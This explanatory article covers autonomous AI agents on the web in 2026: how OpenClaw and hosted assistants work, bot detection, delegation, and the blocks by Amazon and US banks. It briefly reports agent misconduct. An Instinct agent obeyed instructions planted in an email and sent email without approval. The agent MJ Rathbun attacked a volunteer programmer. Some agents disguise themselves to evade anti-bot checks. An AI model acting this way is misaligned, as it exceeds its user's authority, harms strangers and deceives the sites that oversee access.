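# Autonomous AI agents on the open internet: identity, claims of authority and friction with websites

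## Persistent agents and what a website can see of them

A persistent agent is an AI system that keeps running between instructions. It has a memory, tools such as a web browser, and often its own accounts, so it can answer email, book a table or post on a forum while its user is asleep. The operator sets the agent up and keeps it running, and the user is whoever it acts for, though they may be the same person. Its sites are the places it visits, such as shops, banks, forums and volunteer software projects.

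By the autumn of 2026, large companies were offering such agents to the public, and some sites had begun to block them. Brent Maynard, who works on security strategy at Akamai, which sells bot management to websites, says Amazon blocked Meta's agent from its store on 20 September and JPMorgan blocked outside agents from customer accounts on 13 October. Much of the conflict arises because site owners often cannot tell an agent from the person it works for, or either of them from a thief, and have little means of checking what an agent says about itself.

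### How a persistent agent works

OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source program that people run on their own computers to operate a language model as an agent. The model takes in text and returns text. It keeps nothing from one call to the next and does nothing until a program calls it. OpenClaw assembles the text, sends it to a model (SiliconANGLE reports that it supports models from more than half a dozen providers), carries out the action that the reply requests, and sends the result back to the model. It repeats this until no steps remain.

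OpenClaw agents differ from one another mostly in the contents of a folder of text files, which the project's documentation lists on a page called *Agent workspace*. SOUL.md holds the persona, tone and boundaries, IDENTITY.md holds a name and an emoji, USER.md holds the user's preferences, and AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions. Daily logs and a file of longer-term notes, MEMORY.md, serve as memory. The program places much of this material in the model's input when the agent wakes, with "no compilation step, no schema, no deploy", according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*.

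Changing an agent's personality takes only a text editor, and the agent can do some of the editing itself. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the default set of instructions, directs the model to write lessons into AGENTS.md and lets it revise its memory files without asking. After a few weeks, an agent may be running partly on instructions that no person wrote or has read.

A scheduled wake-up, called the "heartbeat", makes the agent persistent. In the first version of OpenClaw's heartbeat, the program called the model every 30 minutes by default, each time with the same instructions to read the checklist in a file named HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and return a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. The sample checklist in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* starts with a quick scan of the inboxes for anything urgent. OpenClaw discarded the acknowledgements, so a user heard nothing about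 an uneventful wake-up. If the checklist existed but was empty, the program skipped the run to save the cost of a model call. If there was no checklist, the run went ahead and the model chose what to do.

Later in 2026, the project moved heartbeats into its general scheduler. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a default job called "Proactive check", which still runs every 30 minutes but has private notes attached to it instead of using HEARTBEAT.md. A fixed schedule like this can leave a pattern that outsiders can measure. Li (2026) used this pattern in *The Moltbook Illusion* to sort the accounts on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

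The default instructions suggest that the agent use its wake-ups to check email, the calendar and social mentions two to four times a day. They also suggest writing to the user after more than eight hours of silence, though not between 23:00 and 08:00 unless something is urgent. The agent may commit and push its own changes to a code repository without asking, but it should ask before any public or outbound action that the user did not request. That last rule matters most to strangers, but it is only an instruction in a prompt, so it works only as far as the model follows it. There are also technical barriers, but the operator has to switch some of them on. By default, the agent's file tools can access the rest of the computer as well as its own folder.

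The model uses the web by clicking and typing in a browser. According to the documentation of OpenClaw's browser tool, this can be a separate browser profile that only the agent uses, or the user's own Chrome, already signed in to the user's accounts. On a Mac, users can also copy cookies from their everyday browser into the agent's. For sites that need a login, OpenClaw's *Browser login* advises users to sign in by hand and not to give the model their passwords, because automated logins often trigger anti-bot defences and can lock the account.

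An agent can also have its own accounts. One sample configuration in the heartbeat documentation sends an agent's messages through a Telegram account called "ops-bot" with its own access token. An operator can similarly give the agent an email address or a code-hosting account, and the people it contacts then see a name that doesn't belong to a person.

### Agents that a company runs for its customers

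Muse, Instinct and Dots, the consumer assistants of autumn 2026, have nearly the same parts, but each runs in a company's cloud and serves many users. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a separate virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) for each user that holds the agent, its browser, the user's data and the credentials for any service the user connects. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, Muse also has a file system and a terminal, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can name their agent, give it an avatar and watch its browser at work.

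As Meta describes it, its agent Muse has more safeguards between it and the outside world than OpenClaw does by default. Meta says a second agent, the Sentinel, runs separately on the same machine and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Meta also says Muse asks the user before sending an email or making a purchase, keeps an audit trail the user can read, and has a password store that lets it use passwords without seeing them. Even if all of this works, the password store protects the user against a model that leaks secrets but does nothing for a shop, whose server receives the same login whether or not Muse can see the password.

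Instinct, made by Spear Street Technology, was open by invitation only. The software vendor Vellum describes it as a persistent cloud computer with a browser and stored credentials, which the user reaches by text message or phone call. Captain Compliance's *Instinct's AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox* points out that Instinct can finish a booking by fetching a one-time code from the user's Gmail. According to Maynard, its terms appoint Instinct as the user's agent for binding transactions, a stronger legal claim than is usual for software.

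OpenAI announced Dots on 29 September 2026. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and saved passwords that the model cannot see, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. When a dot has no task, it does research in the background through the user's connected apps. OpenAI restricts that mode to reading, so the agent cannot send messages or control the browser. If the restriction works as described, it is a firmer limit than a written request that the agent ask first. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users* reports that OpenAI has also previewed specialist dots for companies, with "their own identity and credentials".

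For sites, the consumer assistants differ from OpenClaw mainly in who operates them. A person who installs OpenClaw at home is usually both operator and user, and a site may never learn that person's name. A company operates each consumer assistant, and a site can write to that company, bargain with it or sue it. The numbers are also larger. The Indian Express reports that the research firm Sensor Tower put Muse's downloads at about 2.8 million in its first two weeks.

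### One request at the shop's server

Suppose a user, Ana, asks her agent to buy a pair of running shoes. The agent opens its browser and requests the product page from a shop. The shop wants to know whether the visitor is Ana, her agent, or an impostor, such as a thief with her password or a reseller's bot posing as a shopper's assistant. It can check five things.

The network address shows where the request entered the internet. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so its requests come from data-centre addresses. Such an address suggests automation, but people who browse through a company network or a privacy service can also have one. An OpenClaw agent on Ana's laptop has the same address as Ana, and an impostor can rent an address in an ordinary home.

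The user-agent string is a line of text in which the client identifies itself, for instance as a certain version of Chrome. The client can put anything in it. An agent that drives a real copy of Chrome sends Chrome's string, which is accurate but doesn't show whether a person or an agent is controlling the browser.

Cookies are small pieces of text that a server stores in a browser and gets back on later visits, which shows that it is probably the same browser as before. If Ana's agent has attached itself to her Chrome, or she has copied her cookies to the agent's browser, the agent looks like a returning customer to the server, as would a thief who had stolen the cookies.

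A login shows that the visitor has Ana's password. Ana may have typed it, stored it with Meta, or lost it to a phishing page. Many sites also email a one-time code to check that the account's owner is present, but an agent or a thief with access to Ana's inbox can supply the code too.

The remaining signal is behaviour, such as click speed, page order and pointer movement. Agents differ from people in these respects, and bot-detection services use them to score visits. According to Maynard, Muse, Instinct and Dots have user-agent strings that indicate a browser, but their behaviour indicates automation. The score does not show whom the automation serves, so relaxed thresholds let malicious bots through along with shoppers' agents. Strict thresholds cause customers' purchases to fail, and Maynard reports that retailers already hear complaints about this. A shop also can't safely exempt every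 visitor that resembles Muse, because anyone who imitates Muse well enough would be exempt too.

An undeclared agent, like Ana's, arrives through an ordinary browser session without saying that it is an agent. Some agents declare themselves. Dots' cloud browser, for example, sends signed requests, which carry a cryptographic signature that a site can check against a published key. If a site blocks that browser, OpenAI suggests that users have the dot try their own connected computer. Maynard writes that the dot does not declare itself when it browses from there.

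Two older devices were supposed to deal with automated visitors. The first, robots.txt, is a plain text file at a standard address on a site, in which the owner lists the pages that automated clients should leave alone, with separate rules for particular clients if needed. The file is only a request, which the server cannot enforce. It worked tolerably for search engines because their operators wanted sites to recognise them. Google, for example, published its crawler's name and network addresses so that sites could check whether a visitor calling itself Googlebot was genuine. But a rule against a named shopping agent has no effect on an agent that identifies itself as Chrome, and an impostor can simply ignore the file. It is also unclear whether a file written for crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, covers a program that fetches one page at a customer's request.

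A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that people are meant to pass and programs to fail, such as picking out the photographs with a bus in them. Language models that can interpret images can now solve such puzzles, and an agent can also hand the puzzle to its user and then continue. Moltbook tried the reverse, a CAPTCHA meant to admit only agents, but *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reported that people could get past it by hand or with a language model. Even a CAPTCHA that worked perfectly would block Ana's agent along with the reseller's bot, and would admit a human thief as well as Ana.

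### Authentication, authorization and delegation

Security engineers distinguish three steps that a login box combines. Authentication is checking who or what is making a request. Authorization is deciding what that requester may do. In delegation, a user gives an agent limited power to act for them, such as permission to spend up to $120 on shoes this week.

When Ana gives an agent her password, only two of the three happen. The shop authenticates the agent as Ana and authorizes it to do everything she may do, from changing the delivery address to closing the account. Any limits she set are in her conversation with the agent, which the shop cannot see. If the agent exceeds them, the shop's logs record the action as Ana's. Maynard makes this point about banks, which cannot tell whether the customer directed an action inside an account, because the agent is using credentials that the customer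 handed over and "nothing in the request says otherwise".

Proper delegation would leave a trace at the website. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of technical standards for agents, describe such delegation as a grant of authority that someone can verify and follow back to a person or organisation with legal standing. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, each handover must narrow the permitted actions. Practice is well behind this, even inside companies. According to figures cited in *AI Identity*, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as parties with their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys and others lend them an employee's credentials.

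### What an agent may claim about itself

Since a server can establish so little from its own signals, a site may have to rely on what an agent or its software states. These statements fall into five kinds, and each needs different evidence.

| The claim | An example | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | "I am an AI agent running on GPT-6 Astra." | A signed statement from the company that hosts the model |
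| Who operates it | "Meta runs me." | A signature that matches a key Meta has published |
| For whom it acts, and within what limits | "Ana asked me to buy one pair of shoes for at most $120." | A grant from Ana that the shop can verify and she can withdraw |
| That it decides for itself | "Nobody told me to write this post." | Records of the agent's instructions, its schedule and its user's messages |
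| That it has behaved as it says | "I bought the shoes and kept no copy of the card number." | Logs that the agent cannot alter, from the shop, the bank or the operator |

A claim about what an agent is may concern any of three things that Otsuka and colleagues distinguish: the model (the trained weights), the agent (a model with a particular prompt, persona and set of tools) and the workload (the particular process running on a particular machine). Engineers can already certify a workload well, but the certificate proves only that a trusted process is at the other end of the connection, not what that process will do next. For models, there is little beyond the developer's published description, which does not prove that a given service runs the model it describes. Everything about the agent can change from one day to the next, because its prompt, persona file and credentials can all be edited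 or stolen.

It is easier to prove who operates an agent when the operator is a company that can publish a key. A person who runs OpenClaw at home could also publish one, but a key that isn't tied to a known identity only shows that the same unknown operator has returned. A valid signature from Meta doesn't show that Ana wanted shoes, so the website would also need a grant from Ana.

The two remaining claims concern an agent's history, which no credential can cover. After MJ Rathbun, an agent account, published an attack on a volunteer programmer in February 2026, outsiders argued over whether anyone had directed it, but the operator held the records that could have settled the question. The claim that nobody directed an agent is also vague. 10a Labs describes the agents on Moltbook as having "delegated agency", meaning that they post without a prompt for each message, but people wrote the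 files that fix their beliefs and manner. An agent that acts without a new prompt may therefore still be following instructions someone wrote earlier.

The same model can give different outputs for the same input, so an agent's good behaviour yesterday is weak evidence of how it will behave today. The shop can check the order and the price against its own records, but not whether the agent kept the card number. Muse's audit trail might help with that, but it goes to the user, not the shop.

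### Six views of what should be done

People who build, use or have to deal with these agents disagree about which claims a site needs to check and who should bear the consequences when a check fails. Their views fall into six groups.

- Sites should decide which agents enter, and an agent that conceals what it is has no right to be there.
- An agent is its user's tool, much like a browser, and should have whatever access the user has.
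- Agents should sign their requests, so that a site can recognise an operator's agents and shut out imitations.
- An agent should carry proof of whom it acts for and of what that person has allowed it to do.
- The law should hold operators and users responsible for what their agents do, so that a person answers for the harm even when no site spotted the agent.
- Agents that run for a long time should have identities of their own, with a record that follows them from site to site.

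## The case for letting sites decide which agents enter

A shopkeeper can ask a visitor to leave without proving that the visitor has done damage. People who think sites should decide which agents enter want the same rule online. They argue that the site pays for the servers, bears many of the losses when a visit goes wrong, and cannot see the person who sent the agent. An agent that conceals what it is takes the decision away from the site, which cannot refuse an agent it doesn't recognise.

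A shop that wants agents can still admit them all. The claim is only that the shop decides whether to let them in, and that Ana can't decide on its behalf.

### What it costs a site not to see its customers

*Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a post by Cloudflare's product director Bryan Becker, lists 14 problems that agents create for websites. Cloudflare carries traffic for websites and sells them bot protection. According to Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, the company argues that sites bear the burden of nearly all of these problems. The list covers agents that run in a company's cloud, such as Muse and Dots. Cloudflare treats agents on the user's own computer, such as OpenClaw, separately.

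The post's example is Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* (2026) describes two problems she has with businesses that have no complaint about Ezra herself. When one client disputes a purchase, the store can't prove which client authorised it because the store dealt only with Ezra. When another client uses Ezra to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can stop the guessing only by banning Ezra, which locks out the other three clients.

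Disputed card purchases are expensive for shops, which may lose both the goods and the money if they lose the dispute. In "friendly fraud", a customer asks the card company to reverse a payment that the customer authorised. The shop can normally answer with its records, which may show that the order came from the same browser and address as the customer's last ten orders. If Muse placed the order, the records show a machine in Meta's cloud. They look the same whether Ana's agent bought a second pair of shoes that she never asked for or she asked for them and changed her mind.

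Shared subscriptions are a problem for newspapers, streaming services and other businesses that sell access by the person, so they look for accounts used from too many places. Lee's *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* gives the example of a single account used from New York, London and San Francisco within five minutes. If everyone sharing a password uses the same company's agent, their visits can all come from one cloud, and the business no longer sees the different locations. An honest subscriber may also be mistaken for someone sharing a password if her agent's requests come from several data centres in one afternoon.

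The same thing happens to many fraud checks. The "impossible travel" rule, for example, flags an account when two logins are too far apart for one person to have made the journey in time. Gradient's *Why Web Authentication Breaks for AI Agents* lists other checks that rest on similar assumptions: that people walk away from their desks (session timeouts), that each person uses one device (device fingerprinting), and that people click at human speed (rate limits). An agent can fail all of these checks while doing exactly what its user wanted. Gradient describes the same failure as Cloudflare even though its commercial interest is roughly the opposite, since it invests in companies that build browser agents.

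Bans cause the most trouble for innocent users. When a site could tie a device, a browser and an address to one person, it could build up trust in that person over time and withdraw it without affecting anyone else. Many users of a hosted agent now look identical, so banning one often bans them all. Cloudflare offers a partial remedy called a hashed user ID, a code it computes from the username on a particular site, which lets the site block one account without blocking the agent's other users. This works only after the visitor has supplied a username, and it works poorly against Ezra's password guesser, who may try a different username each time.

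Agents also cause problems for sites because they lack human limits. They work around the clock and in parallel, and Cloudflare points out that many sites plan their capacity and income on the assumption that visitors get tired. A publisher that relies on advertising earns nothing from a page that an agent reads and summarises, since nobody sees the advertisement. The publisher also doesn't know how the text will be used. Cloudflare notes that a fetched article might end up in one person's private report or in the training data of a model with a million users, and the site can't tell the two requests apart.

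Sites had some of these problems before agents, because people have long shared passwords and hidden behind VPNs, which route a user's traffic through another company's machines. A site could block the VPN and ask the customer to switch it off. Cloudflare argues that this option disappears once most customers arrive through an intermediary. Rijo observes that Cloudflare's post gives no figure for current agent traffic and no date for when most customers will arrive this way.

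Cloudflare's list is therefore better evidence of the kinds of cost than of their size. Cloudflare sells the controls that would reduce these costs, and its partner in the project, Tools for Humanity, sells a form of identity check. Cloudflare's baseline advice to most sites is still to allow agents that it has verified, and it wants a scheme, Trusted Agent Delegation, that lets sites tell an agent's users apart. The scheme's principle is that a site should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a user who comes through an agent as well as one who comes directly. Sites that defend their right to refuse agents also want back some of the information they used to have.

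### How much of the traffic is agents

More than half of the traffic that reaches sites on Cloudflare's network is automated, according to the company's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026). The figure is often cited in arguments about shopping agents, but it also covers crawlers. A crawler fetches pages its operator chose, with no customer waiting for them, while a shopping agent fetches a page because a customer wants something, such as a pair of shoes.

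The measurements also vary with the method. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (2026) reports that Cloudflare's live statistics service, Radar, attributed 60.6% of requests for web pages to bots in the week to 10 August 2026. The article notes that this category includes search crawlers and scanners, so the figure is an upper limit on agent traffic. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* put bots at 35% of visits, using data from more than 5,000 websites. One figure is a share of requests and the other a share of visits, and each company measures the sites that use its products. Both companies sell tools for managing bots, which gives them a reason to stress how many there are.

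Known Agents also divides bots by type. About 28% of bot traffic was related to AI, or roughly a tenth of all visits. Search engine crawlers made up 22.8% of bot traffic, crawlers for search-marketing firms 19.7%, and assistants that fetch a page to answer someone's question 3.8%. Known Agents has a separate category for agents that operate a real browser on a person's behalf, but it was not on the list of the most active types, where the smallest entry had 0.2%. The index may miss the agents that matter most here, because it can easily count an agent that presents itself as Chrome as a human visitor.

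Sites' best evidence for their complaints about bandwidth costs concerns crawlers. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare Wades Into the Battle Over AI Consent and Compensation* mentions a sports site that reportedly received 13 million AI-bot visits in a month and only 600 human users. No comparable figures are available for consumer agents. Becker expects bots to go from 51% of traffic to 99% "pretty quickly", but he says this is a personal belief.

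Shops were slow to act on the crawlers they already had. Maynard cites a July 2026 Akamai report that commerce sites received 47.9% of the AI bot traffic on Akamai's network in the second half of 2025. Commerce companies monitored more than 90% of AI bot activity without acting on it, and allowed about three-quarters of the rest without restriction. Akamai takes this as a sign that shops need its products, but it could equally mean that few shops had yet found the traffic costly enough to stop.

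Measurements of how well bots comply with robots.txt disagree. Known Agents reports that bots follow the file's rules 98.5% of the time, but it sells a service that writes these files, and compliance can only be measured for bots that are recognised. *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (Kim, Bock, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test, in which the researchers changed the robots.txt files on their own university's websites and tracked 130 self-declared bots over 40 days. The bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all. The researchers had no product to sell, but they studied a single institution, whose visitors may differ from a shop's.

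Falsified user-agent strings are harder to count, because a successful fake looks like an ordinary browser. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that it had tested the AI search company Perplexity by setting up new domains with robots.txt files that forbade crawling. It said that when it asked Perplexity about these domains, the answers drew on their pages. Cloudflare also reported that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests continued under a user-agent string for Chrome on a Mac, at an estimated 3 to 6 million a day across Cloudflare's network. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for its own, and that fetching a page at a user's request is not crawling. Outsiders can't easily establish whose traffic it was, and traffic logs can't settle whether robots.txt applies to agents like Ana's.

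The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 agents, using public documents and correspondence with their developers. For most of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Some developers had designed their agents to get past anti-bot protection and imitate human browsing. A survey of documents can miss what a product does in use, and this one predates Muse and Dots. Still, it supports the complaint sites make most often, that a site willing to admit declared agents can't apply that policy to agents that don't declare themselves.

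### Amazon's refusal, and whose consent counts

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, and within a week it was the most popular free app in Apple's US store. Amazon asked Meta to keep the agent off Amazon's site, Meta refused, and Amazon blocked the agent on 20 September. Bishop (2026) was the first to report the block, in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, and wrote that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency.

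According to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*, Amazon said that Meta had not asked permission, that Muse did not identify itself, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Muse could also open account pages and order histories when a user told it to. Meta's password store may address the worry about leaks, but it does not address Amazon's other complaint, quoted in SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*, about an "undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts". Amazon keeps customers' order histories on its servers and has promised to protect them.

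Amazon's terms require an agent to include a line of identifying text in its web requests. An impostor can copy that line, so the rule does little for detection. It is mainly useful as a contract term, because an operator that omits the line has broken a clear condition and can't claim it didn't know what Amazon wanted. The contract became more important after a court ruling in Amazon's earlier dispute with Perplexity weakened Amazon's position under federal anti-hacking law.

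Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* reports that shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon also saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent's access violates conditions Amazon's customers have agreed to. This is an argument about consent. Ana can let an agent spend her money and read her email because both are hers. But her account at a shop is a set of permissions that the shop granted on certain terms, and if those terms exclude agents, she has no permission to pass on to one. Similarly, a theatregoer with a non-transferable ticket can't send a friend in her place.

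The argument depends heavily on how fair the terms are. Few customers read them, and a company with Amazon's market share can write terms that serve its own assistant. One of Amazon's assistants, Buy for Me, shops on other companies' websites. Amazon says the agent identifies itself and lets brands opt out. That is better than ignoring their wishes, as Amazon says Meta did. But an opt-out lets the agent in until the brand objects, so Amazon does not quite follow the rule of prior permission that it wants Meta to follow. Bishop sees the block as part of a wider fight over who will control the shopping experience and the relationship with the customer.

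Amazon loses little by refusing agents. TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* predicts hardly any effect on its total sales, since people mostly use agents to research products and then buy for themselves. A smaller shop may lose the sale to a competitor whose site works with agents. Maynard, citing TechCrunch, lists Yelp, eBay, Zillow, Pizza Hut, Adidas and several airlines among the sites where users say their agents were turned away. Some of those refusals were deliberate, and others came from old anti-bot software working as designed. He advises shops to decide action by action, letting agents browse the catalogue freely but examining every checkout. A shop that does this still exercises its right to decide, and it harms customers less than if it blocked agents from the whole site.

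### Volunteer projects

Open-source software projects have a different concern, which is their volunteers' time. Anyone can propose a change to the code, and a volunteer then has to read it. An agent can take minutes to write a proposal that takes a person an evening to review, and the agent's user has no authority over the reviewer's time. Several projects have adopted rules about this, which differ in how much AI use they allow.

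Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned contributions made with AI tools in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, a program that simulates computers, adopted a similar rule in 2025. Its contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and the project considered it unclear how they could do so for a language model's output. Both rules cover a person who pastes in ten lines from a chatbot as well as an agent that works alone.

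LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, adopted a policy in early 2026 that permits AI help but requires contributors to read and review generated material before they ask anyone else to. Contributors remain accountable for that material as its authors. The policy also bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval. The stated reason is that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time needed to review it. Matplotlib, a plotting library for Python, likewise requires a human who can show that they understand the change. The agent MJ Rathbun attacked one of Matplotlib's volunteers because he had closed its submission.

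No project can reliably tell whether a person read the code before submitting it. The rules work mainly on contributors who care about their reputation, and they let a maintainer close a submission without arguing over its merits. MJ Rathbun was easy to refuse because its website described it as an OpenClaw agent. A rule that catches only agents that identify themselves gives the others a reason not to disclose what they are, and Amazon's identifying line creates the same incentive.

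### What the banks closed and what they left open

The banks' measures differed a good deal, though they came within about ten days of one another in October 2026 and headlines tended to treat them as a single ban. National Law Review (2026) describes the positions of JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Schwab, and IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* also covers Bank of America and Morgan Stanley.

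| Bank | What it announced | What agents could still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October: outside agents may not act in retail customers' accounts | Read some data, such as balances, through Plaid or a similar connector |
| Citi | 16 October: third-party agents may not log in to accounts or transact directly | Read limited data through certain connectors |
| Charles Schwab | 16 October: it blocks unauthorised agents, including those that try to move money | Schwab was developing connections that would allow reading but no transfers |
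| Bank of America | 14 October: it is working with AI companies so that a human authorises money leaving an account | Read balances through authorised connectors |
| Morgan Stanley | By 22 October: it blocks third-party agents from its platforms | No exception reported |

Wells Fargo chose not to block agents outright and instead rewrote its terms so that the customer bears the risk.

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned that there could be thousands of "rogue agents". According to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*, a spokeswoman gave a narrower reason, that it is unsafe for third parties to obtain customers' credentials and log in on their behalf, so the bank does not allow it. Her reason is better because it also applies to well-behaved agents. Any agent with Ana's password can do whatever she can, whether at a bank or at the shoe shop.

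Read-only access avoids this by placing a connector, such as Plaid, between the bank and the agent. Ana authorises the connector to fetch certain data, and the agent receives her balance without getting a session in which it could pay a bill. The bank knows which company is asking and can cut that company off without changing Ana's password. Maynard considers this a reasonable interim arrangement with two gaps. An agent can still do harm by acting elsewhere on what it reads, and many useful tasks, such as changing an address or redeeming a reward, involve neither reading nor moving money.

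JPMorgan had an earlier, similar dispute with Plaid. According to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*, the bank found in 2025 that only 13% of the data requests it received came from customers making transactions. The dispute ended when Plaid agreed to pay for access. The episode supports the complaint that outsiders load a site's servers with requests no customer is waiting for, but it also shows that payment could resolve the bank's objection to sharing data.

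US law has not settled who may insist on access. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that required banks to share account data, free of charge, with third parties the customer had authorised. Bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court in Kentucky stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule. A proposed revision went to the White House for review in August 2026. The open questions include whether banks may charge and who counts as a customer's representative, so a future rule could give an agent a right of access that it doesn't have now.

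### Cheap deposits

Critics suspect the banks of protecting their income. Many customers leave money in checking accounts that pay about 0.1% a year when they could earn between 3.3% and 5% elsewhere, and banks lend that money out at a profit. On $10,000, the difference between 0.1% and 3.3% is $320 a year, which people forgo mostly because moving money is a nuisance. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned that agents could move these balances out automatically, and National Law Review cites an estimate that this might cost banks $47 billion a year. Bank shares came under pressure in September after Muse reached the top of the app charts.

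The banks' own products strengthen the suspicion. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) reports that JPMorgan is piloting Smart Cash, a tool that forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves funds to maximise yield. So the bank is willing to let its own software move customers' money for better returns, while it blocks outside agents from their accounts.

JPMorgan's reply rests partly on its history. In NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan's AI Restrictions Explained*, its finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, describes competition for deposits as an old problem, and the bank has opposed credential sharing on security grounds for years. The bank therefore probably did not invent the security argument in September to deal with Muse. The block also does little to protect deposits. A read-only agent can still tell Ana every morning that she is losing money and where to move it,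 though she has to make the transfer herself. And Amazon, which has no checking accounts to protect, refused the same agent three weeks earlier, though for its own commercial reasons.

A bank can be right about the danger and also profit from keeping agents out, so the motive alone proves little, and what banks do next will be better evidence. The risk of shared passwords justifies closing the login page to agents, but it doesn't justify permanently refusing to build a safer way to move money, with a spending limit and customer confirmation, or reserving such a route for the bank's own software. Bank of America is at least negotiating with AI companies about human approval and who pays for mistakes. JPMorgan says it is committed to secure connections for agents but has given no timeline, and the longer it goes without one, the more reasonable the suspicion about deposits becomes.

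### No confirmed losses

The second objection is that the banks blocked agents before the agents had harmed anyone. Gulf News, summarising the Reuters and Axios reports of 22 October, found no confirmed case of a customer losing money. Axios had reported that some agents telephoned call centres or seemed to go beyond their instructions, but Morgan Stanley blocked agents even though it said it had seen no rogue ones on its systems. Schwab's chief executive said the number of blocked attempts there was not high. National Law Review puts it at 10 to 20 a week and PYMNTS at dozens.

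Defenders of the banks can answer that it is too early to judge the risk by confirmed losses. Muse had been available for about five weeks when Dimon spoke. If an agent made an unwanted transfer with Ana's password, the bank's records would attribute it to Ana, and investigators would first have to find out that an agent was involved. Early testers of Instinct, working outside the banks, have also found evidence that the risk is real. One planted instructions in an email and watched the agent follow them, so it might also obey a stranger's email asking for a payment. Another found that the agent had sent an email without approval.

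But an industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents that use customers' credentials. If so, they should have noticed any wave of losses, and the absence of one is mildly reassuring. If they can't spot the agents, the absence of losses is weak evidence of safety, but a block on undeclared agents would also stop only the ones that are easy to detect. The customer's permission also counts for something even without the bank's, and the same source cautioned against calling this activity unauthorised when the account holder had shared the login voluntarily.

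Precaution makes most sense where a mistake is large and hard to undo. A bank that waited until a hundred accounts had been emptied before blocking agents from its login page would be hard to defend, especially since its customers can still pay their bills without agents, as they did before. A shop that blocks agents from reading the price of running shoes can't point to any comparable danger, so it would have to justify the block by cost or by its right to choose its visitors.

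## The case for treating an agent as its user's tool

People who hold the second view say that Ana is the visitor and the agent is a tool she shops with, rather than a separate visitor the shop can admit or refuse. She wouldn't need a shop's permission to use Chrome or, if she were blind, a screen reader (a program that reads pages aloud). On this view, she is like a theatregoer who brings opera glasses, whereas defenders of sites may compare her to one who lends out a non-transferable ticket.

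People who build browsers have long seen them as the user's tool, and their technical name for a browser is "user agent". Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post whose author used to work at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, describes a long-running dispute over who controls the page. Sites want the browser to show what they designed, including advertisements, while users expect it to help them block the advertisements or translate the text. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, tells engineers to put users' needs first when interests conflict.

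In an agentic browser, a language model also reads the pages and chooses which links and buttons to press. The shop doesn't have to build anything for the agent or agree to its presence. The agent can skip the sponsored products in Amazon's results and rank the rest by Ana's preferences. Educated Guesswork compares this to a personal assistant, which executives routinely have and most people can't afford.

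### Why the makers of these tools resist identification

Supporters of the tool view distrust Amazon's demand that agents include a line of identifying text, because Amazon could use it to block them. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. Perplexity says Amazon is hostile because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. PPC Land's *Why Amazon’s $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* puts that advertising business at $68.6 billion, so the motive is at least plausible.

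The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a non-profit that defends civil liberties online, developed the competition argument in an appeals court brief joined by Mozilla and three other groups. McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, point out that Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, covers only what Amazon sells. Comet can compare several shops, but if Amazon can keep it out, the comparison omits the world's largest seller and is much less useful to Ana.

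Airlines have used the same anti-hacking law against fare-comparison services. McSherry and colleagues cite an estimate that undermining these services costs travellers $7.3 billion a year, with some fares more than 20% higher. The figure can't be applied to other goods, such as running shoes, but it suggests how much sellers can gain when customers struggle to compare prices.

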